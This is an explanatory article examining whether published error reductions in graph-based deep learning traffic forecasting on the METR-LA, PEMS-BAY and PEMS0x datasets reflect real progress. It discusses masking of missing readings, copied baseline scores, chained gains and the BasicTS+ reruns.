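# Do reported gains in deep learning traffic forecasting reflect real progress?

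## The forecasting task, the standard datasets and the models

Traffic forecasting means predicting road conditions, most often the speed or number of vehicles at fixed points, from a few minutes to about an hour ahead. Good forecasts can help road authorities set traffic lights and relieve congestion. Statisticians have worked on the problem for decades with linear time-series methods. Since about 2018, much of the research has moved to spatial-temporal graph models, neural networks that forecast conditions at many road sensors at once. They combine a model of each sensor's history with an exchange of information between linked sensors. *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (Jiang and Luo, 2021) reviewed 212 papers from 2018 to 2020 alone.

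A typical deep learning traffic forecasting paper proposes a new model and reports a lower error than earlier models on some of the same six Californian datasets. Researchers disagree about how much of the reduction reflects better forecasting. The disagreement is often about details that a paper covers in a line or two, such as how missing readings are treated when calculating the error, so those details come first here.

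### The task

A network of N sensors delivers one reading per sensor every five minutes. The model receives the last twelve readings from all of them, an hour of traffic, and has to produce the next twelve. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, a paper presented at a conference in 2018 and known by its model's name, DCRNN, framed the problem as the search for a function h. With twelve steps on each side it reads

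$$\left(\hat X^{(t+1)},\dots,\hat X^{(t+12)}\right) = h\left(X^{(t-11)},\dots,X^{(t)};\,G\right)$$

where X^(t) holds the readings of all N sensors at time t, the hat marks a forecast, and G is a graph: a list of sensors and of weighted links between them. Many models also receive the time of day and the day of the week. Traffic repeats itself from week to week, so a model with a clock has an advantage over one without.

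Researchers cut the recording into overlapping windows of 24 steps, twelve as input and twelve to predict. METR-LA, the most popular dataset, has 34,272 steps, which gives 34,249 windows. Using the last fifth as the test set gives about 6,850 windows, or some 17 million forecast values across 207 sensors and twelve steps. That count overstates the evidence, because neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 steps and the whole test covers about 24 days of traffic in one county.

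### The six standard datasets

Li and colleagues released METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, which both record average speed. METR-LA comes from loop detectors (wire coils in the road surface) on highways in Los Angeles County. PEMS-BAY and the four flow datasets come from PeMS, the Performance Measurement System of California's transport department. According to *Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017), PeMS has more than 39,000 sensor stations, and researchers combine their 30-second samples into five-minute values. Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a sensor in those five minutes.

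| Dataset | Area | Quantity | Sensors | Five-minute steps | Period that the steps fill | Usual split | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Los Angeles County | speed | 207 | 34,272 | 1 March to 27 June 2012 | 7:1:2 | about 24 days |
| PEMS-BAY | San Francisco Bay Area | speed | 325 | 52,116 | 1 January to 30 June 2017 | 7:1:2 | about 36 days |
| PEMS03 | North Central California | flow | 358 | 26,208 | 1 September to 30 November 2018 | 6:2:2 | about 18 days |
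| PEMS04 | San Francisco Bay Area | flow | 307 | 16,992 | 1 January to 28 February 2018 | 6:2:2 | about 12 days |
| PEMS07 | Los Angeles area | flow | 883 | 28,224 | 1 May to 6 August 2017 | 6:2:2 | about 20 days |
| PEMS08 | San Bernardino area | flow | 170 | 17,856 | 1 July to 31 August 2016 | 6:2:2 | about 12 days |

The periods in the table are calculated from the step counts, at 288 steps a day, because the published dates are unreliable. Li and colleagues describe PEMS-BAY as six months of data but give its end date as 31 May, while its step count runs to the end of June. *GAS-PFN* (Natter, Vu and colleagues, 2026) still gives the period as January through May. *Automated Dilated Spatio-Temporal Synchronous Graph Modeling for Traffic Prediction* (2022) gives the end date of PEMS07 as 31 August, although the step count it reports ends more than three weeks earlier.

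Wrong dates don't affect a model's score, but differences in the graph might. The 2022 paper lists 547 links in PEMS03, while *Addressing Spatial Indistinguishability in Spatiotemporal Prediction via Optimal Transport-Guided Masking* (2026) lists 574, which looks like a typo. For PEMS-BAY, some papers list 2,369 links and others 2,694. The difference is exactly 325, the number of sensors, so the larger count presumably includes a link from each sensor to itself. For PEMS08, some papers list 295 links and others 277, a difference with no obvious explanation.

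Researchers split each dataset chronologically. They train the model on the earliest part, use the middle part (the validation set) to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and test the model on the last part. A random split would put nearly identical windows into both the training and test sets. The training, validation and test shares are 70, 10 and 20 percent for speed data and 60, 20 and 20 percent for flow data. Prabowo, Shao and colleagues (2023) used both ratios in *Because Every Sensor Is Unique, so Is Every Pair* only to match earlier work.

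Some papers depart from this custom. Natter and colleagues split all six datasets 7:1:2, which leaves a sixth more training data for flow than usual. *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019) split the speed datasets 6:2:2 and rescaled speeds to lie between 0 and 1, whereas Li and colleagues had used z-scores, which subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Such choices, along with the input features, the training procedure and the error calculation, make up the protocol of a comparison. The difference between two scores from different protocols reflects the protocols as well as the models.

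### Error measures

Papers report three measures. Write y for a true reading, ŷ for its forecast, e = ŷ − y for the miss, and Ω for the set of the n readings that count. Then

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\Omega}|e_i|$$

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\Omega}e_i^2}$$

$$\mathrm{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\frac{|e_i|}{y_i}$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, in miles per hour or in vehicles. The root mean squared error (RMSE) penalises large errors more heavily. Errors of 2, 2 and 2 and errors of 0, 0 and 6 both have an MAE of 2, but the RMSE is 2 for the first set and about 3.5 for the second. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) has no unit, which allows a rough comparison between datasets, but small errors become large percentages when the true value is low. For example, a forecast of four vehicles when two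 passed is an error of 100 percent.

The error metrics depend heavily on which readings Ω includes. In these datasets a zero usually stands for a missing reading, so researchers commonly leave zeros out, a practice called masking. For example, a sensor might record speeds of 60, 50, 0 and 40, where the zero comes from a detector fault, against forecasts of 57, 52, 55 and 44. The absolute errors are 3, 2, 55 and 4. With masking, three readings count, and the MAE is 9/3 = 3.0. Without masking, the same forecasts give an MAE of 64/4 = 16.0, and the RMSE rises from about 3.1 to 27.6. The masked MAPE is 6.3 percent, and the unmasked MAPE is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

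How much masking matters depends on the dataset. *Graph Markov Network* reports that 8.11 percent of values are missing in METR-LA and 0.003 percent in PEMS-BAY, and Li and colleagues' counts of observed readings give the same figures. Speeds in METR-LA average about 58 miles per hour, excluding the zeros that mark missing readings. If gaps were as common in the test weeks as overall, forecasting normal traffic at every gap would therefore add nearly 5 miles per hour to a model's unmasked MAE, which is more than the entire masked error of a good model. An unmasked score also rewards a model for learning to guess when a detector will fail, which is not a traffic forecasting skill.

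PEMS-BAY has so few gaps because the data provider had already filled most of them by interpolation, according to *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022). Some of its "observed" readings are therefore estimates. The case for masking zeros is a little weaker for flow, because an empty road at night can have a true count of zero. *STGAtt* (2025) still excludes zero flows because they often indicate road closures or system errors.

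Most researchers also use masking in training, where their models minimise the masked MAE, but some use the plain MAE. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the plain version tends to give worse results. It also lists differences in how papers' code calculates the same measure, including how it handles batches, the portions into which a program divides the test data. If two batches of equal size have mean squared errors of 4 and 36, averaging their roots gives an RMSE of 4.0, while pooling the errors before taking the root gives 4.5.

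For the speed datasets, papers usually report the error at single horizons, meaning the forecast for exactly 15, 30 or 60 minutes ahead, while for the flow datasets they usually report one average over all twelve steps. The average is lower than the 60-minute error because it includes the easier forecasts for the next few minutes. On METR-LA, for example, the same model can have an error of 3.5 at 60 minutes and 3.0 on average.

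### DCRNN: diffusion over the road map

DCRNN begins with the road map. For every pair of sensors Li and colleagues measured the distance along the road and turned it into a weight,

$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{dist}(v_i,v_j)^2}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ if } \mathrm{dist}(v_i,v_j)\le\kappa,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the distances and κ a cut-off. Two sensors at a distance of σ get a weight of 0.37, and at twice that distance, if the cut-off allows a link at all, 0.02. Road distance makes more sense here than distance in a straight line. Detectors on opposite carriageways may stand a few metres apart and record quite different traffic.

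The next ingredient is diffusion. Divide each row of W by its sum, and the row becomes a set of shares that add up to one, like the probabilities of a random walker who steps from sensor to sensor. Multiplying the current readings by this matrix replaces each sensor's value with a weighted average of its surroundings. If a sensor gives a share of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to one neighbour and 0.2 to another, and the three speeds are 60, 30 and 50, the result is 49: the slow traffic next door has pulled the value down. Multiplying a second time brings in the neighbours' neighbours. DCRNN adds up several such steps, each with a trainable coefficient θ, in both directions along the road:

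$$X_{:,p}\star_G f_\theta = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\theta_{k,1}\,(D_O^{-1}W)^k + \theta_{k,2}\,(D_I^{-1}W^{\top})^k\right)X_{:,p}$$

Here X_{:,p} is one feature, such as speed, at all sensors, and D_O and D_I are the diagonal matrices of row and column sums used for the division. The term for k = 0 is the sensor's own value. The second half of the sum reverses the walk, because downstream congestion affects a sensor differently from upstream traffic. Li and colleagues set K to 3.

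Diffusion handles space but has no memory. For that DCRNN uses a gated recurrent unit, a standard network component that goes through a sequence step by step and carries along a hidden state H, a list of numbers (64 per sensor in DCRNN) that summarises the sequence so far. At each step the unit computes a candidate state C from the new reading and the old state, and an update gate u between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture:

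$$H^{(t)} = u^{(t)}\odot H^{(t-1)} + (1-u^{(t)})\odot C^{(t)}$$

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Another gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. An ordinary unit computes the gates and the candidate with matrix multiplications. Li and colleagues replace these multiplications with the diffusion formula, so what a sensor retains depends on its neighbours' readings and states as well as its own.

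The full model consists of two stacks of these units, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the twelve known readings and passes its final state to the decoder, which produces the forecasts one at a time. Each forecast is the input for the next, so errors can build up. To train the decoder to work from its own imperfect forecasts, a technique called scheduled sampling gives it the true previous reading with a probability that falls towards zero during training, and its own forecast otherwise.

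### Graph WaveNet: a graph learned from the data

A road map may be the wrong graph. Two linked sensors can behave independently, and two distant ones can move together because they lie on the same commute. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, let the model find the links itself. Each sensor gets two embeddings, short lists of ten numbers that start out random and that training adjusts along with everything else. One describes the sensor as a source of influence and the other as a target. With the embeddings of all sensors stacked into the matrices E₁ and E₂, the learned graph is

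$$\tilde A_{adp} = \mathrm{SoftMax}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_1E_2^{\top})\right)$$

The product gives a score for every pair of sensors. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and SoftMax turns each row into weights that sum to one. A row with scores of 2, −1 and 0 becomes 2, 0 and 0 after ReLU and roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 after SoftMax. Because SoftMax gives even zero scores a small weight, the learned graph connects every sensor with every other, although Wu and colleagues say that ReLU removes weak connections. For METR-LA the graph has 42,849 weights, all derived from 4,140 embedding numbers.

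Graph WaveNet adds this graph to the two directions of the road graph, P_f and P_b:

$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{K}P_f^kXW_{k1}+P_b^kXW_{k2}+\tilde A_{adp}^kXW_{k3}$$

where X is the input to the layer, Z its output, and the matrices W hold trainable weights (not the road weights from before). Without a road map the third term can work alone. What it learns need not resemble a map at all. Prabowo and colleagues, whose own model builds its graph by the same formula, compared the learned links with the road links and found a cosine similarity of 0.02, where 1 would mean the same pattern of links and 0 no overlap. Many of the learned links joined sensors that lie far apart.

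Graph WaveNet also handles time differently from DCRNN. Instead of a recurrent unit, it uses small filters that slide along the sequence. Each filter combines the value at one step with the value one or two steps earlier, so it never uses later values. Eight such layers, alternating between gaps of one and two steps, cover thirteen steps, just enough for the twelve inputs. A graph layer follows each time layer. The model outputs all twelve forecasts at once, so no forecast depends on an earlier one.

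### Later models

Much of the later work changes how sensors exchange information. Prabowo and colleagues use attention, a mechanism that computes its weights from the current input, so the link between two sensors can be strong in the morning rush and weak at night. The attention in PDFormer (2023) accounts for the time a disturbance takes to travel from one place to another. STAEformer (2023) uses a plain transformer, the attention-based design behind language models, and relies on learned embeddings of place and time for its accuracy. STID has no graph layer and instead attaches a trainable label to each sensor. Shao and colleagues report that it does about as well as the graph models with much less computation.

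Pre-trained models differ in how they are trained. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are general forecasters trained on series from many fields, and they can forecast traffic without further training. Natter and colleagues trained a model on artificial traffic that spreads over parts of real road networks. To forecast for a new city, the model needs some past readings from that city as examples, but its parameters don't change.

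### Three questions about progress

A lower published forecasting error is evidence that a newer model is more accurate only if both models ran under the same protocol and the gap between them is wider than chance would produce between two training runs of a single model.

The size of a reported gain depends on the baseline, the method a new model has to beat. *ST-GFM* (2026) reports an error 12.2 percent below Graph WaveNet's for 60-minute forecasts on METR-LA. However, it compares fresh runs with published numbers, so the 12.2 percent may include the effects of seven years of changes in data handling and training as well as a better design. A weak baseline also inflates the gain. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated simple linear methods and found that the apparent advantage of graph networks shrank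 considerably on several benchmarks, while the linear methods were more accurate on others.

The third claim is that the graph is the reason for the gain. A model may well improve instead because it has the time of day as an input, or sensor embeddings, or a better training recipe. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that the most effective methods learn their graph rather than take it from the road map, and therefore asks how much spatial structure contributes. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?*, removed the graph layers and kept comparable accuracy, but their model still received the recent readings of neighbouring sensors as plain inputs. A test of the graph has to specify whether it removes the road map, the graph layers, or all use of other sensors' readings, because the error may respond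 differently to each.

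## What the published scores claim

The claim of steady progress is based on the numbers the papers report. The 60-minute MAEs published from 2018 to 2026 for the two speed datasets fit in one table.

### Sixty-minute scores from 2018 to 2026

Five of the models come from papers not yet introduced. *GMAN* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used attention to let one sensor's influence on another change with the traffic. *Dynamic Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Traffic Prediction* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presented DGCRN, which generates a new graph at every time step. This paper comes from a different group than DCRNN. *Heterogeneity-Informed Meta-Parameter Learning for Spatiotemporal Time Series Forecasting* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presented HimNet, whose parameters vary with place and time. *How Different from the Past?* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposed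 ST-SSDL, which compares the last hour with the average for the same hour of the week. *SIMBAD* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) added readings from the previous day and the previous two weeks.

The scores for these five models come from their own papers. *ST-GFM* quotes the other scores from the original papers, except for the last row, which is its own result. All scores are in miles per hour.

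| Year | Model | Main addition | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DCRNN | diffusion over the road map | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| 2019 | Graph WaveNet | graph learned from the data | 3.53 | 1.95 |
| 2020 | GMAN | attention across sensors and time steps | not tested | 1.86 |
| 2020 | MTGNN | another way of learning the graph | 3.49 | 1.94 |
| 2021 | DGCRN | new graph at every time step | 3.44 | 1.89 |
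| 2022 | STEP | pre-training on long traffic histories | 3.37 | 1.79 |
| 2022 | D2STGNN | separate handling of local and spreading traffic | 3.35 | 1.85 |
| 2023 | MegaCRN | memory of typical traffic patterns | 3.38 | 1.88 |
| 2023 | Trafformer | joint attention over space and time | 3.41 | 1.88 |
| 2023 | STAEformer | learned embeddings of place and time | 3.34 | 1.88 |
| 2024 | STD-MAE | separate pre-training for space and time | 3.40 | 1.77 |
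| 2024 | HimNet | parameters that vary with place and time | 3.37 | 1.84 |
| 2024 | TITAN | several specialised sub-networks | 3.08 | 1.69 |
| 2025 | T-Graphormer | transformer with information about the graph | 3.19 | 1.63 |
| 2025 | ST-SSDL | comparison with the weekly average | 3.37 | 1.86 |
| 2026 | SIMBAD | readings from past days and weeks | 3.66 | 1.84 |
| 2026 | ST-GFM | training on the frequency content of traffic | 3.10 | 1.58 |

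In the first five years, the best METR-LA score fell 7 percent, from 3.60 to 3.34, and the best PEMS-BAY score fell 14 percent, from 2.07 to 1.79. The two drops are almost equal in miles per hour (0.26 and 0.28), but the percentage for PEMS-BAY is twice as large because its errors were smaller to begin with.

On METR-LA, progress then seems to stall. Eight models from 2022 to 2025 have scores between 3.34 and 3.41, with no trend. TITAN is an exception, with a score 8 percent below STAEformer's, a bigger drop than in the five years before it. Including the newest models roughly doubles the total drops since DCRNN, to 14 percent on METR-LA and 24 percent on PEMS-BAY, both with ST-GFM. These large recent gains come from three papers, and the tests in *ST-GFM* did not include new runs of TITAN or T-Graphormer.

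### How small gains add up to 15 or 20 percent

Individual papers claim much less. Zheng and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 4 percent for GMAN on forecasts an hour ahead. Li, Feng and colleagues claim 2 to 4 percent for DGCRN on the two speed datasets, and Lee and colleagues claim 4.12 percent on average for SIMBAD. The next table compares each new model's 60-minute MAE with that of the best baseline in the same paper. A minus sign means the new model has the lower error.

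| New model | Best baseline on METR-LA | Change | Best baseline on PEMS-BAY | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAN | not tested | – | Graph WaveNet, 1.95 | −4.6% |
| DGCRN | GMAN, 3.44 | 0.0% | GMAN, 1.86 | +1.6% |
| HimNet | Graph WaveNet and MegaCRN, 3.51 | −4.0% | MegaCRN, 1.90 | −3.2% |
| ST-SSDL | MTGNN, 3.47 | −2.9% | MegaCRN, 1.89 | −1.6% |
| SIMBAD | LHMformer, 3.34 | +9.6% | LHMformer, 1.93 | −4.7% |
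| ST-GFM | TITAN, 3.08 | +0.6% | T-Graphormer, 1.63 | −3.3% |

A total of 15 to 20 percent over about five years is what a reader can get by chaining such gains. Graph WaveNet's published error on PEMS-BAY is 5.8 percent below DCRNN's. Add GMAN's 4 percent, the upper end of DGCRN's range, and HimNet's 4.0 percent on METR-LA, and the result is

$$1 - 0.942\times 0.96\times 0.96\times 0.96 \approx 0.167$$

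or about 17 percent from 2019 to 2024. One more gain of 3 percent would make it 19. But the scores at the two ends of this chain are much closer together. From DCRNN to HimNet, the error falls by 6.4 percent on METR-LA and by 11.1 percent on PEMS-BAY.

Part of the gap comes from jumping between datasets, and part from the baselines. Suppose that the k-th paper reports an error E_k for its new model and B_k for its best baseline, and that E₀ is the error of the model at the start of the chain. Multiplying the reported ratios gives

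$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{E_k}{B_k}=\frac{E_K}{E_0}\,\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{E_{k-1}}{B_k}$$

The first factor on the right is the true change from the start of the chain to the end. The second factor equals one if every paper compares its model with the previous model in the chain, at that model's published score. If the baselines are weaker than that, the second factor is below one and the chain overstates the gain.

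HimNet and ST-SSDL, for example, report gains of 4.0 and 2.9 percent on METR-LA, which would compound to 6.8 percent, yet both models have an error of 3.37. The ST-SSDL paper does not include HimNet among its baselines, although the two papers share several authors. Its strongest baseline on METR-LA is MTGNN, a model from 2020. ST-SSDL's error is less than half a percent lower than HimNet's on PEMS04 and PEMS07, and higher on PEMS-BAY and PEMS08. Neither paper compares its model with STEP or STAEformer, whose published errors on METR-LA were already 3.37 and 3.34.

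For the flow datasets, even the starting point for measuring gains is uncertain. Lee and colleagues report an average error of 16.81 vehicles for DCRNN on PEMS08, while Dong and colleagues report 15.22. HimNet's error of 13.57 is 19 percent below the first figure and 11 percent below the second.

### Different horizons, inputs and error calculations

The gains in the chain also apply to different horizons. GMAN is better than Graph WaveNet at 60 minutes on PEMS-BAY but worse at 15 minutes, with an MAE of 1.34 against 1.30. On METR-LA, DGCRN improves on the best baseline by 2.6 percent at 15 minutes and 2.0 percent at 30 minutes, but only ties with GMAN at 60. Multiplying GMAN's 60-minute gain by DGCRN's 15-minute gain therefore doesn't give the improvement at any one horizon.

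Some newer models also receive more than the last hour of readings. STD-MAE's pre-training uses three days of history on PEMS04 and a week on PEMS08, according to *ST-GFM*. SIMBAD receives readings from one day, one week and two weeks before the hour it forecasts. When Lee and colleagues removed the weekly readings, SIMBAD's error on PEMS08 rose from 12.58 to 14.55, above the best baseline's 13.50. Without those readings, SIMBAD was also less accurate than the best baseline on the other three flow datasets. Its lead therefore depends on the extra data, which only two of the eleven baselines, ASTGCN and LHMformer, have in a similar form. Using more data is a legitimate way to improve a forecast, but the gain is weak evidence of a better network design, since an older model might benefit from the same readings.

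The treatment of missing readings can change a score by far more than any of the claimed gains. AGCRN, a graph model from 2020, has a 60-minute MAE on METR-LA of 3.62 in the DGCRN paper, 3.59 in the ST-SSDL paper and 6.04 in the SIMBAD paper. On PEMS-BAY, the same papers give 1.96, 1.94 and 2.11. The most likely explanation is that the researchers handled gaps differently in training or testing, since METR-LA has many gaps and PEMS-BAY has almost none. A subtler difference is that the mask in *ST-GFM* leaves out every reading of 1 or less, not only the zeros.

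Jiang and Luo warned in their 2021 survey that even studies of the same dataset may use different subsets, splits and methods of filling in missing data, and they limited their table of state-of-the-art results to those they considered comparable. Even careful reviewers can confuse datasets, because some have nearly the same name. The survey describes PeMSD7 as 883 sensors in May and June 2012, but those dates belong to PEMSD7(M), a dataset of speeds from 228 sensors. The dataset with 883 sensors, called PEMS07 above, records flow in 2017. The survey's list of studies that used PeMSD7 includes both the paper that introduced the speed data and papers on the flow data. ST-SSDL has an MAE of 3.08 miles per hour at 60 minutes on the speed data and 19.19 vehicles on average on the flow data, so a mix-up between these two would be obvious, but a different split or way of filling gaps would be much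 harder to spot.

### The case for real progress

Despite these problems, every later model in the first table has a lower published error than DCRNN on both speed datasets, except SIMBAD, whose error is not lower on METR-LA, and GMAN, which has only one score. The models come from research groups in several countries and work in quite different ways. If the gains were only noise, more of the later models should have had higher errors than DCRNN.

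Comparisons within a single paper avoid some of the problems of chaining, and they also support the optimists. Gao and colleagues found that ST-SSDL had a lower MAE than all thirteen baselines on six datasets, three of speed and three of flow. The margins over the best baseline were small, between 1.6 and 3.4 percent, measured at 60 minutes for speed and on average for flow. In their table, DCRNN has MAEs of 3.54 on METR-LA and 1.97 on PEMS-BAY, which are lower than in its original paper, but ST-SSDL's are still about 5 percent lower on both.

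The published gains extend beyond California. Zheng and colleagues tested GMAN on traffic volumes from 95 sensors in Xiamen, China, and its error an hour ahead was 4 percent below Graph WaveNet's. They report a p-value below 0.01 for that difference. Li, Feng and colleagues released a dataset of speeds on 500 road segments in Beijing, where traffic is more congested than on Californian freeways. They put DGCRN's improvement there at around 6 percent, but the improvements in their table are smaller. DGCRN's MAE is 4.8 percent below the best baseline's at 15 minutes, 3.6 percent at 30 minutes and 0.2 percent at 60.

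This evidence makes it likely that forecasts have improved somewhat since DCRNN, but it is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Researchers seldom publish a new model that loses to the old ones, so a list of published models will show gains even if many attempts failed. The papers are also not independent. Ten of the baselines in the HimNet and ST-SSDL papers have the same scores on all the datasets the papers share, so both comparisons almost certainly rely on the same runs. For DCRNN and Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the GMAN and DGCRN papers also report the same MAE at every horizon as the list of original scores in *ST-GFM*.

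Some papers also describe their results as more consistent than they are. Dong and colleagues write that HimNet beats all baselines on all datasets, but in their table two baselines have lower errors on PEMS03. HimNet's error is 15.11, compared with 14.57 for MegaCRN and 14.59 for Graph WaveNet, which was then five years old. Gao and colleagues claim the best result on every measure, but STID has a lower MAPE on PEMS04.

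### What the list leaves open

Published scores alone don't show whether an improvement came from a better design or a change of protocol, or what the graph contributed. Most scores are also reported without indicating how much they would vary between training runs.

These gaps in the evidence are large compared with the gains in question. *ST-GFM* retrained STAEformer and a reduced Graph WaveNet and got errors 3.7 to 7.7 percent lower than the published ones, a difference as large as the gains claimed for most new models. The ST-SSDL paper reports an error of 3.54 for DCRNN, almost the same as the 3.53 that Graph WaveNet originally reported as an improvement on DCRNN.

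## Old models rerun under one protocol

A rerun avoids most of these problems because the same researchers train the old and new models with the same data handling, loss and error calculation. Shao and colleagues ran the largest such comparison with BasicTS+, a benchmark of more than 45 forecasting models and 20 datasets. They began by observing that papers report quite different scores for the same model.

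### Two models in ten papers

Shao and colleagues collected scores for DCRNN and Graph WaveNet on PEMS04 and PEMS08 from ten papers. All ten use twelve time steps to predict the next twelve, and both models' code is public, so the scores should be close. The table shows the average MAE in vehicles.

| Where the score appears | Graph WaveNet, PEMS04 | DCRNN, PEMS04 | Graph WaveNet, PEMS08 | DCRNN, PEMS08 |
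|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five papers from 2020 to 2022 | 25.45 | 24.70 | 19.13 | 17.86 |
| STGODE paper, 2021 | 24.89 | 24.63 | 18.28 | 17.46 |
| STG-NCDE paper, 2022 | 24.89 | 21.22 | 18.28 | 16.82 |
| Z-GCNETs paper, 2021 | 28.15 | 21.22 | 20.30 | 16.82 |
| AGCRN paper, 2020 | not listed | 21.22 | not listed | 16.82 |
| ASTGNN paper, 2022 | 19.36 | 23.65 | 15.07 | 18.22 |
| BasicTS+ rerun | 18.80 | 19.66 | 14.67 | 15.23 |

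On PEMS04, the highest published error for Graph WaveNet is 45 percent above the lowest, and rerunning the model gave an error below every published one. The published errors for DCRNN are closer together, but its rerun error is also lower than all of them.

The five papers in the first row report the same MAE, RMSE and MAPE for both models on both datasets. Separate training runs would not produce such a match, so the later papers almost certainly copied the scores from the first. The STG-NCDE paper seems to have taken its Graph WaveNet score from one earlier paper and its DCRNN score from another. Copying keeps an old model's baseline score fixed while new models improve from year to year.

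The bad scores also reverse the ranking of Graph WaveNet and DCRNN. Nine of the papers list both models, and in eight of them Graph WaveNet is less accurate on both datasets. In the rerun, Graph WaveNet is more accurate, as it was on the speed data in its own paper. A reader of only those eight papers would conclude that learning a graph from the data had made traffic flow forecasts worse.

### What BasicTS+ keeps the same

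BasicTS+ runs every model through the same three pieces of software. The first prepares the data, converts readings to z-scores and adds the time of day and the day of the week. The second trains the model, using masked MAE as the default loss. The third calculates the errors, in vehicles or in miles per hour, with one implementation of each measure.

The training settings still differ between models, because a learning rate that suits one network may work poorly for another. Shao and colleagues kept each model's published architecture and started from its published settings. They then ran a grid search over settings such as learning rate and batch size for each model on each dataset, aiming to at least match the original paper's results.

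This rule sets a minimum standard but doesn't ensure that every model gets the same amount of tuning. It also doesn't apply to DCRNN and Graph WaveNet on the flow datasets, because their original papers report results only on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY.

### Three causes of spurious differences

From the code behind earlier papers, Shao and colleagues identified three causes of the variation: data processing, training configuration and the calculation of errors.

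Data processing mainly means normalisation, usually with either z-scores or a fixed range such as 0 to 1. If flows range from 0 to 900 vehicles with a standard deviation of 150, an increase of 150 vehicles is 1 in z-scores but only 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. A learning rate that works well on one scale may be too high or too low on the other. The scale from 0 to 1 also depends on the most extreme readings, so a single faulty detector reading of 1,800 vehicles would halve every other value.

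However, normalisation is unlikely to explain the worst scores, because the ASTGNN paper used the fixed range and its score for Graph WaveNet is the closest to the rerun.

The training configuration includes the loss. The STGODE and Z-GCNETs papers used the plain MAE, which counts missing readings as true zeros, and their scores for Graph WaveNet are 24.89 and 28.15. The reason this can do harm is that the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the possible outcomes. If a share p of the training targets are false zeros, scattered at random, the model learns to forecast a slightly low value, at the quantile

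$$q=\frac{0.5-p}{1-p}$$

of the true readings. With the 8.1 percent of missing values in METR-LA, q is 0.46 instead of 0.50, which hardly matters.

Long gaps are worse because after an hour of zeros, the next reading is probably another zero, so the median is zero and the model learns to forecast zero. A masked test doesn't count that forecast while the gap lasts, but when the detector comes back and records 60 miles per hour, the forecast is wrong by 60. One such error in every hundred forecasts adds 0.6 to the MAE, about a fifth of a good model's error on METR-LA.

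Two common training techniques can also change the result. Gradient clipping limits how far a single batch can move the model's parameters. Curriculum learning trains the model first on forecasts for the next few minutes, then gradually adds longer horizons. If only the new model in a comparison is trained with these techniques, it may win because of them.

The third cause is the error calculation, which can change a score even when the forecasts stay the same. Averaging the errors of separate batches distorts the MAE as well as the RMSE if masking leaves the batches with different numbers of readings. If one batch has 1,000 readings and an MAE of 3, and another has 200 readings and an MAE of 6, the average of the two MAEs is 4.5, but the MAE of all 1,200 readings is 3.5.

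Shao and colleagues did not change these settings one at a time, so their study doesn't show how much each contributes. However, published scores for Graph WaveNet on PEMS08 vary by 35 percent, even though only 0.7 percent of that dataset is missing. Masking can hardly account for all of that variation, and poorly chosen training settings are a more likely explanation.

### How the gain shrinks

D2STGNN, a graph model from 2022, ties with STEP for the lowest MAE on PEMS04 in the BasicTS+ rerun, at 18.32. The size of its improvement over DCRNN depends on which DCRNN score it is compared with.

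| Source of DCRNN's score | DCRNN, PEMS04 | Gain to D2STGNN's 18.32 | DCRNN, PEMS08 | Gain to D2STGNN's 14.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five papers with identical scores | 24.70 | 25.8% | 17.86 | 21.1% |
| The AGCRN paper and two later ones | 21.22 | 13.7% | 16.82 | 16.2% |
| BasicTS+ rerun | 19.66 | 6.8% | 15.23 | 7.4% |

In the first row, DCRNN's published error on PEMS04 is 24.70 vehicles and D2STGNN's error is 18.32, about a quarter lower after four years of research. Training DCRNN better removes 5.04 of the 6.38-vehicle difference, leaving only 1.34 for D2STGNN. The contrast is greater for Graph WaveNet, where D2STGNN's error is 35 percent below Graph WaveNet's worst published score but 2.6 percent below its rerun.

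Such inflation is less likely on METR-LA, because the original DCRNN paper includes a properly tuned score on it that later papers could quote. In the rerun, the average MAE falls from 3.03 for DCRNN to 2.88 for D2STGNN, a drop of 5.0 percent. The next table has the rerun scores for all six datasets.

| Dataset | DCRNN (2018) | Graph WaveNet (2019) | D2STGNN (2022) | D2STGNN against DCRNN | D2STGNN against Graph WaveNet |
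|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.88 | −5.0% | −5.0% |
| PEMS-BAY | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.52 | −4.4% | −4.4% |
| PEMS03 | 15.54 | 14.59 | 14.63 | −5.9% | +0.3% |
| PEMS04 | 19.66 | 18.80 | 18.32 | −6.8% | −2.6% |
| PEMS07 | 21.16 | 20.44 | 19.49 | −7.9% | −4.6% |
| PEMS08 | 15.23 | 14.67 | 14.10 | −7.4% | −3.9% |

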